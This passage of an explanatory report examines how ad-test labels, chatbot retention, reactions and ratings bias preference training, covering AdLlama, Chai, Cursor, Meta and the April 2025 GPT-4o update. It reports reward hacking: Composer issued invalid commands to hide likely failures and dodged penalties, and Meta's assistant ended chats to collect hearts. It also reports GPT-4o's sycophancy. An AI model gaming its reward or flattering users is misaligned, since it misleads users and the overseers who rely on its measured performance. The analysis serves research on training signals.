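The 1 is the effect of the ad's content, and the 3 is the gap between the two types of user. B wins if its type P share is more than 33 percentage points above A's. The threshold is much lower when the texts are similar. If the better text led by only 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of 3.1% against 3.3%, a difference of 7 points between the audiences would be enough.

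A control group that sees no ad wouldn't solve the problem, although Meta's developer guide *Split Testing* recommends such a test for measuring the true causal impact of marketing. Nobody can click on an ad they don't see, so the control groups would record no clicks and the estimated effects would still be 2.6% and 3.4%. Each figure is a valid estimate of what one ad achieved with its own audience, but comparing them still mixes the effect of the ad with that of the audience.

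Braun and Schwartz argue that reversals are more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign, where the algorithm can stop showing an ad that does badly. In a test it must keep showing the weaker ad, so it targets the people most likely to click on it, who may click on ads of every kind. In their simulations, divergent delivery distorted the comparison when one type of user was three times as responsive as the other, but made no further difference when both types were equally responsive overall.

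### Evidence that wording changes the audience

In 2018, Braun and Schwartz worked with the City of Detroit on a Facebook test of 14 recruitment ads. Twelve of them advertised three jobs in different wordings, and the other two promoted local charities. All had the same intended audience, people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Over three weeks, 96,150 users saw the ads a total of 533,161 times.

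The ads for the two jobs reached different audiences. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers, which showed mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers, which showed a man in the foreground. The gap is wider when counted by views, which are the basis for click rates. Women accounted for 58% of views of the domestic violence ads and 48% of views of the patrol ads.

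Wording mattered much less. The audience was 50.3% female for emotional texts and 49.2% for more rational ones. The audiences for headlines about serving the community and headlines about advancing one's career differed by less than a percentage point. These comparisons are more relevant to AdLlama because its pairs kept the image the same.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues found a larger effect of wording. They advertised a travel article to users in the United Kingdom without restricting age or gender, and varied the text while keeping the image and link constant. When a language model wrote the text in a style meant for men, 64% of the people who saw the ad were men, compared with 54% for a style meant for women. The audience didn't always shift in the intended direction. People aged 55 and over made up 14% of the audience for an ad with no text,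 but only 8% for two of the three texts written for them.

These texts were aimed at particular groups, so two ordinary versions of an ad would probably have more similar audiences. They also ran as separate campaigns, not as arms of one test. But the experiment shows that text alone can shift delivery by ten percentage points, even for an article with no obvious link to either gender.

A sample ratio mismatch sometimes reveals the problem. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Ads comparison of ads with rounded and sharp corners. The plan was an even split, but the rounded ads got 65,495 views and the sharp ones 83,331, a gap far too large to be chance. As with Upworthy's tests, though, arms of equal size wouldn't prove that the audiences were alike.

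### Meta's audit of its own tests

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) uses data that outsiders lack. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared 181,890 A/B tests with 3,204 tests that had a no-ad control group, which Meta calls Lift tests. In a Lift test, users in both groups go through the same auction, but Meta removes the ad for the control group just before it would appear, so the two groups should contain the same kinds of people.

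The researchers compared the groups on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were familiar, such as age, gender and number of friends. The other 72 were the numbers in Meta's user embedding, a compressed description of each person that the company uses to rank ads. For each characteristic, they calculated a standardised difference by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. Researchers often treat a standardised difference above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, a value of 0.2 corresponds to about 55% women in one group and 45% in the other.

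In the A/B tests, 22% of the standardised differences exceeded 0.2, compared with 0.16% in the Lift tests. This is strong evidence that divergent delivery is common, but part of the gap comes from how the two sets of tests were put together.

For one thing, many advertisers had deliberately changed the intended audience, the budget or the goal between arms. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked separately at 46,912 tests in which these settings and the bidding rules were the same in both arms:

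| Goal set by the advertiser | Tests | Standardised differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversions, such as purchases | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 16,035 | 28.8% |

With an awareness goal, the algorithm is designed to reach many people, whether or not they are likely to respond, whereas with a traffic goal it favours people likely to visit the advertiser's website, which is close to optimising for clicks. Matching the settings did not remove the imbalance in those tests.

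Chance also contributed to the 22%. The researchers used a one-in-ten sample of views and included tests with as few as 30 sampled views in an arm. At that size, about 44% of standardised differences would exceed 0.2 by chance even if the audiences were identical. The Lift tests averaged nearly 5 million users each, so chance hardly affected them. Significance tests provide better evidence because they account for sample size. In the A/B tests, 25% of the differences were significant at the 5% level, where balanced audiences would produce about 5%. The 25% may be somewhat high, because the analysis counted repeated views by one person as views by different people.

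### When the combined effect is the right target

Burtch and colleagues reply that divergent delivery is an intended feature of Meta's A/B tests. Advertisers usually want to know how an ad will perform when Meta delivers it normally, which includes the combined effect of the ad and the audience the algorithm finds for it. If ad B's audience stays 80% type P, its click rate will be 3.4%.

Braun and Schwartz largely agree. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, they advise advertisers to keep using the tests to choose ads for the same platform under the same conditions, but not to decide what to say elsewhere, such as in print or on television. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less about the facts than about which estimand matters.

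The text partly determines who sees the ad, just as a clear forum answer attracts extra readers through links from other sites. Adjusting for the audience would therefore remove part of the text's effect on Facebook, but that adjustment is necessary to find out how the same people would respond to the two texts. If the landscaping company emailed its ads to a list that was half type P and half type Q, A would win by 3.5% to 2.5%.

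Preference training often needs the second estimand. If a reward model learns to score B's style higher, the language model trained with it may use that style for other products and audiences, where the delivery algorithm may not find people who are as likely to click.

### Settings that reduce the imbalance

Burtch and colleagues show that an advertiser can get closer to a balanced test of an ad's content. The arms should have the same awareness goal, intended audience, budget, bidding rules and schedule. The advertiser should choose where the ads appear instead of leaving this to Meta, show each person the ad about once, and change only the ad itself. An earlier test by other researchers also used an awareness goal but let Meta choose the placement, and the audiences still differed in age and gender.

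Very few advertisers use such settings. When Burtch and colleagues required an awareness goal, matching settings, a single still image in each arm and almost no repeat views, only three of the 181,890 tests remained. A search covering two years found 17 more. They also examined one test that was designed to follow their advice and had five ads and more than 1.8 million views.

None of the standardised differences exceeded 0.2 in the first three tests or in the specially designed one, and 2.8% of them did in the other 17. This is encouraging, but 21 tests can't show that the settings work for every kind of ad. Burtch and colleagues don't claim that the settings guarantee balance, and they recommend treating the results as one piece of evidence among several.

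Most advertisers can check balance only on age and gender, because Meta doesn't report the other characteristics. Burtch and colleagues found that when the t-statistic for either was above 1.5, hidden characteristics also tended to be unbalanced. A t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. The usual limit is about 2, so 1.5 is stricter. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the hidden characteristics are balanced.

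An awareness campaign gives a cleaner comparison, but it reaches people who are less likely to click, so the advertiser probably gets fewer customers. Platforms have little reason to offer a better option, since matching ads to people is what they sell. Braun and Schwartz report that an insider at a major platform told them switching off divergent delivery for tests would take two to three years of engineering work.

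### Whether AdLlama's pairs have this problem

AdLlama's pairs probably had less protection than an ordinary A/B test against differences between the people who saw each text. Jiang and colleagues describe Multiple Text Options as a tool that automatically tests and optimises texts to find the most engaging one. Social Media Examiner, a trade publication, says the algorithm chooses the best option for each user. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes a message in Meta's advertising software encouraging advertisers to add texts to "personalize your ad for each person who sees it". If the tool worked this way when Meta collected the pairs, even eligibility to see each text was not random.

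Jiang and colleagues argue that, because the ads were identical in every other way, they can attribute the difference in click rates to the text. But keeping the image and targeting criteria fixed doesn't ensure that the same kinds of people saw both texts, because the criteria only determine who could see the ad, and the algorithm picks from among those people. The paper reports no comparison of the audiences and no correction for the probability of showing each text. Divergent delivery could plausibly have biased the labels, though this has not been established.

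Meta's argument about combined effects is also weaker here, because the texts in one ad compete for the same people. Suppose the intended audience has equal numbers of type P and type Q users, and the tool shows text A to 20% of the type P users and 80% of the type Q users, and text B to the rest. The click rates are again 2.6% for A and 3.4% for B. If the advertiser drops A because it lost, the tool shows B to everyone, and B's click rate falls to 2.5%. Keeping only A would have given a rate of 3.5%. The label is a poor guide even for an advertiser who stays on Facebook, because B's result depended on most of the less responsive users seeing A.

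The 2,000-view minimum also creates a selection problem. If the tool stops showing a text after a bad start, that text may never reach 2,000 views, so clear losers will be missing from the data. The remaining pairs will tend to have similar click rates, so chance and audience differences can more easily make their labels wrong. If the tool also shifts views between texts over time, their raw click rates can mislead in the same way as those from adaptive headline tests.

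These errors would mislead AdLlama only if they don't cancel out. The cache that spoiled some of Upworthy's headline tests did so regardless of the headlines' wording, so its errors should largely have averaged out over thousands of tests. But Meta's algorithm uses an ad's wording to select who sees it. If it tends to show people who click often the texts that mention a discount, thousands of labels will favour discounts because of who saw the ads.

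The gender figures give some idea of how large the problem could be. If one text has a true lead of 0.2 percentage points, a ten-point difference in the share of men, as in El Fraihi and colleagues' experiment, would reverse the label only if men's and women's click rates differed by more than two points, which is a lot when the average is about 3%. With a one-point difference in the share of men, as in Detroit, the click rates would have to differ by more than 20 points, which is impossible at such a low average. Gender alone is therefore unlikely to reverse many labels. But the algorithm's predictions of who will click should separate frequent clickers from other users much better than gender does, and only Meta can see how those predictions differed between two texts.

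Meta could check the pairs in the same way that Burtch and colleagues checked its A/B tests, by comparing the user embeddings of the people who saw each text. It could also show the texts to a small random sample of users. Settling a single pair this way would be expensive. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard rule for the number of users needed in each arm,

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. For click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, it requires about 124,000 people per text.

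Checking the labels as a group would take far fewer views than checking each one. If Meta took 10,000 pairs and showed each text to 100 randomly chosen people, it would have a million views of labelled winners and a million of labelled losers, enough to estimate the winners' average lead to within about 0.05 percentage points. If that lead were much smaller than in the original data, much of the original lead would have come from audience differences or luck.

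### The trial with advertisers

Jiang and colleagues tested the finished model, AdLlama, in a separate trial that randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States access to either AdLlama or the imitation model from which it was trained. The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024, and advertisers could use, edit or ignore the model's suggestions. The outcome was each advertiser's click rate in Facebook's mobile feed, across all the ads they created during the trial that sought an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

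AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the effect could be very small or twice the estimate. The raw click rates differed more, at 3.04% and 3.44%. Adjusting for each advertiser's past click rate, budget, industry and other characteristics removed about half of this gap.

The two groups looked similar before the trial, with an average past click rate of 2.7% in both. Their sizes were 17,632 and 17,217. If Meta planned an even split, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is unusual but well short of the strict threshold analysts use to flag a sample ratio mismatch.

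A gain of 6.7% is large for an online experiment. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of them, say that relative effects are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. Rewriting an advertiser's texts is a bigger change than most website tests make, so a larger effect is believable. But with such a wide interval, the true gain is likely to be below the estimate because of the winner's curse.

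Divergent delivery doesn't invalidate this trial the way it can invalidate a preference pair. The question was which model Meta should give to advertisers, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. If AdLlama's texts reached different people than the imitation model's texts did, that was an effect of using AdLlama and should count in the result.

The trial therefore supports the trained model but does not show that any given label was correct, because a model can learn a useful pattern from unreliable labels. If a certain kind of wording is better, and each label about it has an independent 64% chance of being right, the majority of 100 such labels will favour that wording more than 99% of the time. Training on 7 million pairs can thus succeed even if millions of them are wrong, and even if the model also learns some false patterns, provided the useful ones outweigh them.

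Part of the gain may come from having more text variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others, although both groups created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave the delivery algorithm more texts to match to different people, which could raise the click rate even if no single text was better. The trial can't separate this effect from the effect of better wording.

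AdLlama may also have learned to write texts that the algorithm shows to frequent clickers. This would raise its click rate in the trial, but the number of frequent clickers is limited, and the two groups of advertisers were competing for them in the same auctions. AdLlama's ads would have taken frequent clickers from other ads, including those in the comparison group. The measured difference would then be larger than the gain from giving AdLlama to everyone.

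Meta could test how much the audience differences matter by training a second model in the same way on pairs from randomly chosen viewers and giving it to a third group of advertisers. If that model did no better than AdLlama when both were trained on the same number of equally precise labels, the cheaper pairs from ordinary ad delivery would be good enough for this purpose.

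## Chatbot retention: late outcomes, novelty and the question of which reply earned them

The AdLlama trial compared two models fairly but didn't show that any particular text was better than another. Chatbot companies have the same problem when they measure retention, which is whether a user still uses the product days or weeks later. By then the user may have read hundreds of replies, and a preference label has to rank two of them, which retention alone can't do.

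### Chai's labels and tests

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on these users' behaviour instead of on hired raters' judgements. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model even in 2023, with 6 billion parameters. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

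Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on single replies labelled good or bad. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user then sent another message. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. A log of 50 million partial conversations supplied the labels at almost no cost.

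They tested each reward model against the same chatbot without one. In the short tests, they randomly assigned new and existing users and measured average conversation length, usually over twelve hours. In the longer tests, each group had at least 10,000 new users, who kept the same model for thirty days, and the outcome was the share who used the app on day 30. One of these longer tests compared three reward models, and the table shows how much each raised that share compared with having no reward model.

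| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. One possible reason is that a conversation can also be long because it is going badly, as when a user has to rephrase a question four times. Irvine and colleagues report a margin of about 4.5 points for each retention figure but don't specify whether it is a standard error. If it is, the gap between the first two rows is about twice the gap's own standard error, so it is probably real.

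The paper's abstract states that conversations up to 70% longer translate into more than 30% higher retention, but in this table the model with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

Later projects have kept the basic design but used much stronger models. Meta tested eight public versions of its social chatbot for seven days each, and *CharacterFlywheel* reports that seven of them raised engagement. With the other version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, although that estimate comes from a single week. A reward model trained on user traffic had scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to raise its reward model score instead of pleasing users.

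### Why "retained" is a poor label for a reply

Random assignment makes Chai's thirty-day comparison causal, but the measured effect includes every difference between the models that affects users, such as speed. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A slow model with better replies could therefore lose the test, and labels taken from the result would wrongly mark its replies as worse.

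A company might label individual replies by marking every reply to a returning user as good and every reply to a departing user as bad. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot the same two questions. Ana gets a good answer to the first and a bad answer to the second, and Ben gets the reverse. Ana returns the next month because her project isn't finished, while Ben doesn't because his exam is over.

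| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who returned | Good answer, labelled good | Bad answer, labelled good |
| Ben, who left | Bad answer, labelled bad | Good answer, labelled bad |

Pairing the answers to each question gives one correct preference label and one wrong one. Both labels come from Ana's return, which neither answer affected.

If answers were randomly assigned, then with many users, good answers would become slightly more common among those who return. In an ordinary log, the assignment may not be random. People who use a chatbot for role-play may return more often than people who use it for homework, regardless of what it writes, so a model trained on these labels could learn to turn homework questions into role-play. Copying each user's outcome to every reply they read also makes the dataset look much larger than it is, because a user who reads 500 replies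 produces 500 labels but makes only one decision about whether to return.

Even a reaction to a single reply can depend on other replies. Meta found that users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learned to favour those too. For these reasons, Meta kept predicted reactions out of the reward for reinforcement learning and relied mainly on trained annotators' comparisons.

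### When one reply changes the next prompt

Replies in a conversation also affect what the user writes next. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a vague request by asking a question or by answering at once. After a question, 80% of users write a clear second message. After an immediate answer, 40% do. Half of the users who write a clear second message return the next month, and so do 20% of the others. The return rates are then

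question first: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%,

answer first: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

Asking the question raises retention by 12 percentage points. But an analyst who compares only conversations with equally clear second messages would find no difference, because the question works by making the second message clearer. As with forum votes and views, adjusting for something the text causes removes part of the text's effect.

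To judge the second reply, the analyst must adjust for the message that prompted it, which is a confounder because clear messages lead to both better replies and more returns. But that message is also a consequence of the first reply. A single regression on both replies therefore gives the wrong answer for the first reply if it includes the message, and for the second if it leaves the message out.

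### Randomising replies, conversations or users

One solution is to randomise single replies. At a chosen point in the conversation, the software flips a coin between two replies and records what happens. This identifies the effect of that reply, given the earlier conversation and whatever the chatbot does afterwards. The problem is cost. Suppose 20% of users return after a month and the better reply raises this by 0.1 percentage points. The rule for sample size used earlier for ads, 16σ²/δ², gives

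16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.001² = 2.56 million users for each reply.

If a new model gives each user fifty such improvements and their effects add up, retention rises by 5 points. A test of the whole model would then need only about 1,000 users in each group.

The company could also randomise between two styles of reply fifty times for each user, then check whether users who happened to get more of one style returned more often. Under the same assumptions, this would need about 100,000 users in total. This design estimates the average effect of a style, which is enough to train a reward model to score one style higher but not to rank two particular texts. The analysis must count only replies that every user reached, because the style can affect how many replies a user stays for.

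Chai later built a system that could have supplied such data. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the app picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Users stayed longer with this mixture than with any of the three alone or with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. But Lu and colleagues randomised models within conversations to make the chatbot more varied, and judged it by comparing whole groups of users, so their results don't show which model's replies brought people back.

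Sequential methods try to estimate the effect of a series of replies. Inverse propensity weighting can do this by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices in a conversation and weighting the conversation by the inverse of that product. If each of 20 replies had an equal chance of being formal or friendly, only about one conversation in a million would be friendly throughout, and it would need a weight of about a million. This is the same failure of overlap that made the weights for long texts unusable.

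Another sequential method trains a model to predict, from the conversation so far, the chance that the user will return, then credits each reply with the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 30% to 34% after a reply, the reply gets 4 points. This spreads credit more sensibly than copying the final outcome to every reply, but it can still credit or penalise a reply for new information that the reply didn't cause. For example, when Ben mentions that his exam is over, the prediction falls, and the method may penalise the reply just before his message.

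Adding immediate feedback can make the training signal less sparse. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) trained a recommendation system to bring users back sooner. Removing immediate feedback and keeping only the retention reward increased the time before users returned by 4.7%. However, immediate feedback can bring back the biases that Meta found in reactions.

For most companies, the best use of retention data is a whole-model test, which can show whether a model trained on other labels keeps more users. Such a test can't produce labels for individual replies.

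### Why code completion is easier

A programmer who sees a suggested line of code can accept or ignore it within a second, usually before another suggestion appears. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor used this response to train the completion model it released in September 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

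0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The training method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor released each update to users and collected new data within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement was mostly in avoiding unwanted suggestions. That may be what programmers wanted, but the higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the accepted suggestions were better.

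Acceptance is also only an early sign of quality, since a programmer may accept a line and delete it ten minutes later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training Composer, Cursor's agent for larger tasks, on signals that arrive within about an hour. In an A/B test, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. Composer also became 10% faster, which could explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

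Composer soon learned to exploit gaps in what the reward measured. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The model's own behaviour thus introduced selection bias into the training data. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing the reward.

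Attribution will get harder as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours, or less often, and to judge a complete result when they do. The users' feedback may be clearer, but one judgement will cover hundreds of the agent's actions.

### When the early winner loses

Retention tests take time partly because users' reactions to a new version change over time. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a version is new and fades as users get used to it. Users may also resist a new version at first, which analysts call a primacy effect. For example, users accustomed to immediate answers may initially dislike a chatbot that asks questions, then come to prefer it.

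Suppose a company gives one group of users playful replies, A, and another group plain replies, B. Each week, 20% of the users with B are active on an average day. For users with A, the figure is 19% plus a novelty effect that starts at 4 points and halves every week:

| Week | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 20% | +3.0 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 20% | +1.0 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 20% | −0.5 |
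| 5 | 19.3% | 20% | −0.7 |
| 6 | 19.1% | 20% | −0.9 |

A one-week test produces the label "A beats B". Running the test for six weeks doesn't correct the label if the company averages over the whole period, because A's average lead is still 0.3 points even though A has trailed since week four. The running average doesn't turn negative until week eight. A company interested in the lasting effect should look at the later weeks separately.

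Comparing new users with existing ones can help identify a novelty effect, because new users have no old version to compare with. Chai's retention tests included only new users, and the improvement over the control group grew throughout the thirty days, so a novelty effect is unlikely to explain the results. Rankings can still shift over time among new users. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the model Vicuna began with lower retention than the mixture but lost users more slowly.

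Reversals seem uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that novelty effects are common but mostly change an effect's size, not its sign. At Pinterest, for example, notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find an experiment whose significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

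Changes to content quality are an exception, which matters for preference labels because they compare content. Facebook stopped applying some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube made sensational videos less prominent, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, labels from a short test would have favoured the worse content.

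The general record may also understate how often effects reverse. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms rarely run long experiments and usually reserve them for important changes. If companies stop most tests after two weeks, they will miss most reversals that take three months.

### Google's study of learned behaviour

A long test alone doesn't explain why an effect has changed. Users may have learned something, or the season or another part of the product may have changed how the two versions compare. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated users' learning from these other changes. The study tested whether seeing many or poor advertisements in search results makes people less likely to click on later ones, an effect called ads blindness.

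Their simplest method adds a period after the test in which both groups see the same version, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from what users experienced earlier. However, this gives no results until the test has ended, often after three months.

To measure learning while a test was running, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second group. The first group saw version B every day. The second consisted of different users each day, chosen at random, who saw B for that day only and normally saw the control version, A. On any given day, both groups saw B, but only the first was used to it.

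Suppose that on day 60 the three groups click on an advertisement in these shares of searches:

| Group | Searches with an ad click |
|---|---|
| A every day | 10% |
| B today only | 12% |
| B every day | 11% |

The immediate effect of B is 12 − 10 = +2 percentage points. The learned effect is 11 − 12 = −1 point, and the total is +1. If a holiday changes how people respond to B that day, it affects both groups that see B, so it mostly cancels out of the learned effect.

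Google applied this method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and users learned at a similar rate in all ten. Better ads made people more willing to click. Models based on ad quality predicted the learned effects fairly well, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

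These results led Google to reduce the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, although a short test would have favoured more advertisements. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction was good for both users and the business.

The main weakness is that Google tracked browsers with cookies, which users can delete. The learned effects therefore describe people who kept their cookies, and these people may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that the effects aren't just a quirk of long-lived cookies, because such a quirk wouldn't vary so closely with ad quality.

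A chatbot company could copy Google's design by giving a few randomly chosen users the new model for one day at a time. The results would be harder to interpret than Google's because a chatbot's replies depend on earlier conversations. Someone who has used the new model for weeks might respond differently because they have learned what to expect, or because their chat history contains replies in that model's style. Starting a fresh conversation for everyone on the day of the comparison would help separate these two effects.

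### Using early signals in place of late ones

Since long tests are slow, companies look for a surrogate, an early outcome that can stand in for a late one. Write S for the early signal and Y for the late outcome. The central condition is

P(Y | S, old model) = P(Y | S, new model).

Two users with the same early signal must have the same chance of returning, whichever model they used. This condition fails if the model affects retention in a way the signal doesn't capture. If the company learns the link between the signal and retention from ordinary logs, it must also rule out confounders. For example, people with plenty of free time may have long chats and also return often, without the chats causing the returns.

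Suppose 40% of users who have a long first chat return the next month, and 20% of those who have a short one do. With the old model, half of first chats are long, so 30% of users return. A new model makes 70% of first chats long. If the condition holds, retention should rise to 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.

But suppose the new model lengthens chats by withholding the answer until the fifth message. Users with long chats are now less satisfied and only 30% of them return, so retention falls to 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 27%. The early signal improved while the outcome it stood for got worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Chai's results were less extreme, since retention rose with all three reward models, but choosing between them by conversation length would have meant picking the one with the lowest retention.

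Preference training makes this problem more likely because it reinforces whatever raises the signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant to get more "Love" reactions, a heart users can add to a reply. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. After adjusting for how much people used the assistant on their first day, users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies that day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since friendly people might both give more hearts and be more likely to come back.

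The most heavily trained version received 28% more Love reactions in an A/B test. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model could therefore get more Love reactions by ending conversations, even when the user didn't want to stop. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention rose, and they describe it as much harder to model than reactions because it comes so long after any given reply.

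Surrogates work better for ordinary product decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 arms from 200 tests at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict the effect on the same outcome after 63 days. The predictions and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the arms that showed a significant benefit after 63 days. The overall agreement is probably higher because many arms have no clear effect, and the two methods can easily agree about those.

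The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that an early measurement of the target outcome was often hard to improve on as a predictor. For a chatbot, this would mean predicting later return visits from those in the first week, rather than from chat length or reactions. More complicated methods of predicting from ordinary logs can be badly wrong. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, many of these methods gave biased estimates of the long-run effect of advertising, and some got its direction wrong.

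A surrogate that worked for one kind of change may fail for another. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between visits on day 7 and visits on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Visits on day 7 will rise, but they will no longer predict visits on day 60 as they did before. A company that trains on an early signal should run at least a few long tests on models trained that way, because old tests of other changes can't show whether the signal still predicts the later outcome after training has optimised it.

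### Counting only the users who stayed

A randomised test can give a biased result if the analyst drops the users who left. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom 500 are enthusiasts who send 40 messages a week and 500 are casual users who send 10. The new model annoys 300 of the casual users in its group so much that they stop using the app, but it doesn't change how much the others write.

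| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total messages | 25,000 | 22,000 |
| Messages per active user | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Messages per assigned user | 25.0 | 22.0 |

The new model appears to raise engagement by 26% per active user, but it lowers engagement by 12% per assigned user. The second figure is the causal effect, because random assignment made the groups alike before anyone left. The bias can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that persuades casual users to stay will lower the average among active users.

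Meta's measure of engagement depth can rise when casual users leave, because it averages only over people who used the chatbot during the week. *CharacterFlywheel* also reports breadth, the average share of days on which people were active, with non-users included in the average. One version raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%, so a loss of casual users is unlikely to explain the increase in depth. But the 18.2% still compares two self-selected groups. Measuring total engagement per assigned user would avoid this problem.

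The same bias affects labels for replies late in a conversation. Only users who stayed for fifty messages can react to the fiftieth reply. If a model drives away the users who dislike it, those who remain will rate its late replies highly. A company can reduce this bias by comparing replies at the same point after a fresh random assignment, while both groups still contain the same kinds of people.

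Short tests also miss people who rarely visit, a problem Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's users visit every day and 800 visit about once a month. A new model raises the chance of staying for the rest of the year by 2 points among daily users and lowers it by 1 point among occasional users. Its average effect is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points. But a one-week test includes all 200 daily users and only about 200 occasional users, so the average effect in the test is +0.5 points. Counting each occasional user four times corrects the estimate, provided that those who happened to visit that week resemble those who didn't.

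## ChatGPT in April 2025: users liked the version that was withdrawn

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's default model that had done well in A/B tests, then started withdrawing it four days later because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the model and decide whether it was ready. Such ratings can mislead because people sometimes approve of replies that don't serve them well, and because the few users who leave ratings may differ from the rest.

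### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered the model's memory and used fresher training data.

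The new version passed most of its checks. It did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests compare versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the staff's impressions, which it later described as the wrong call.

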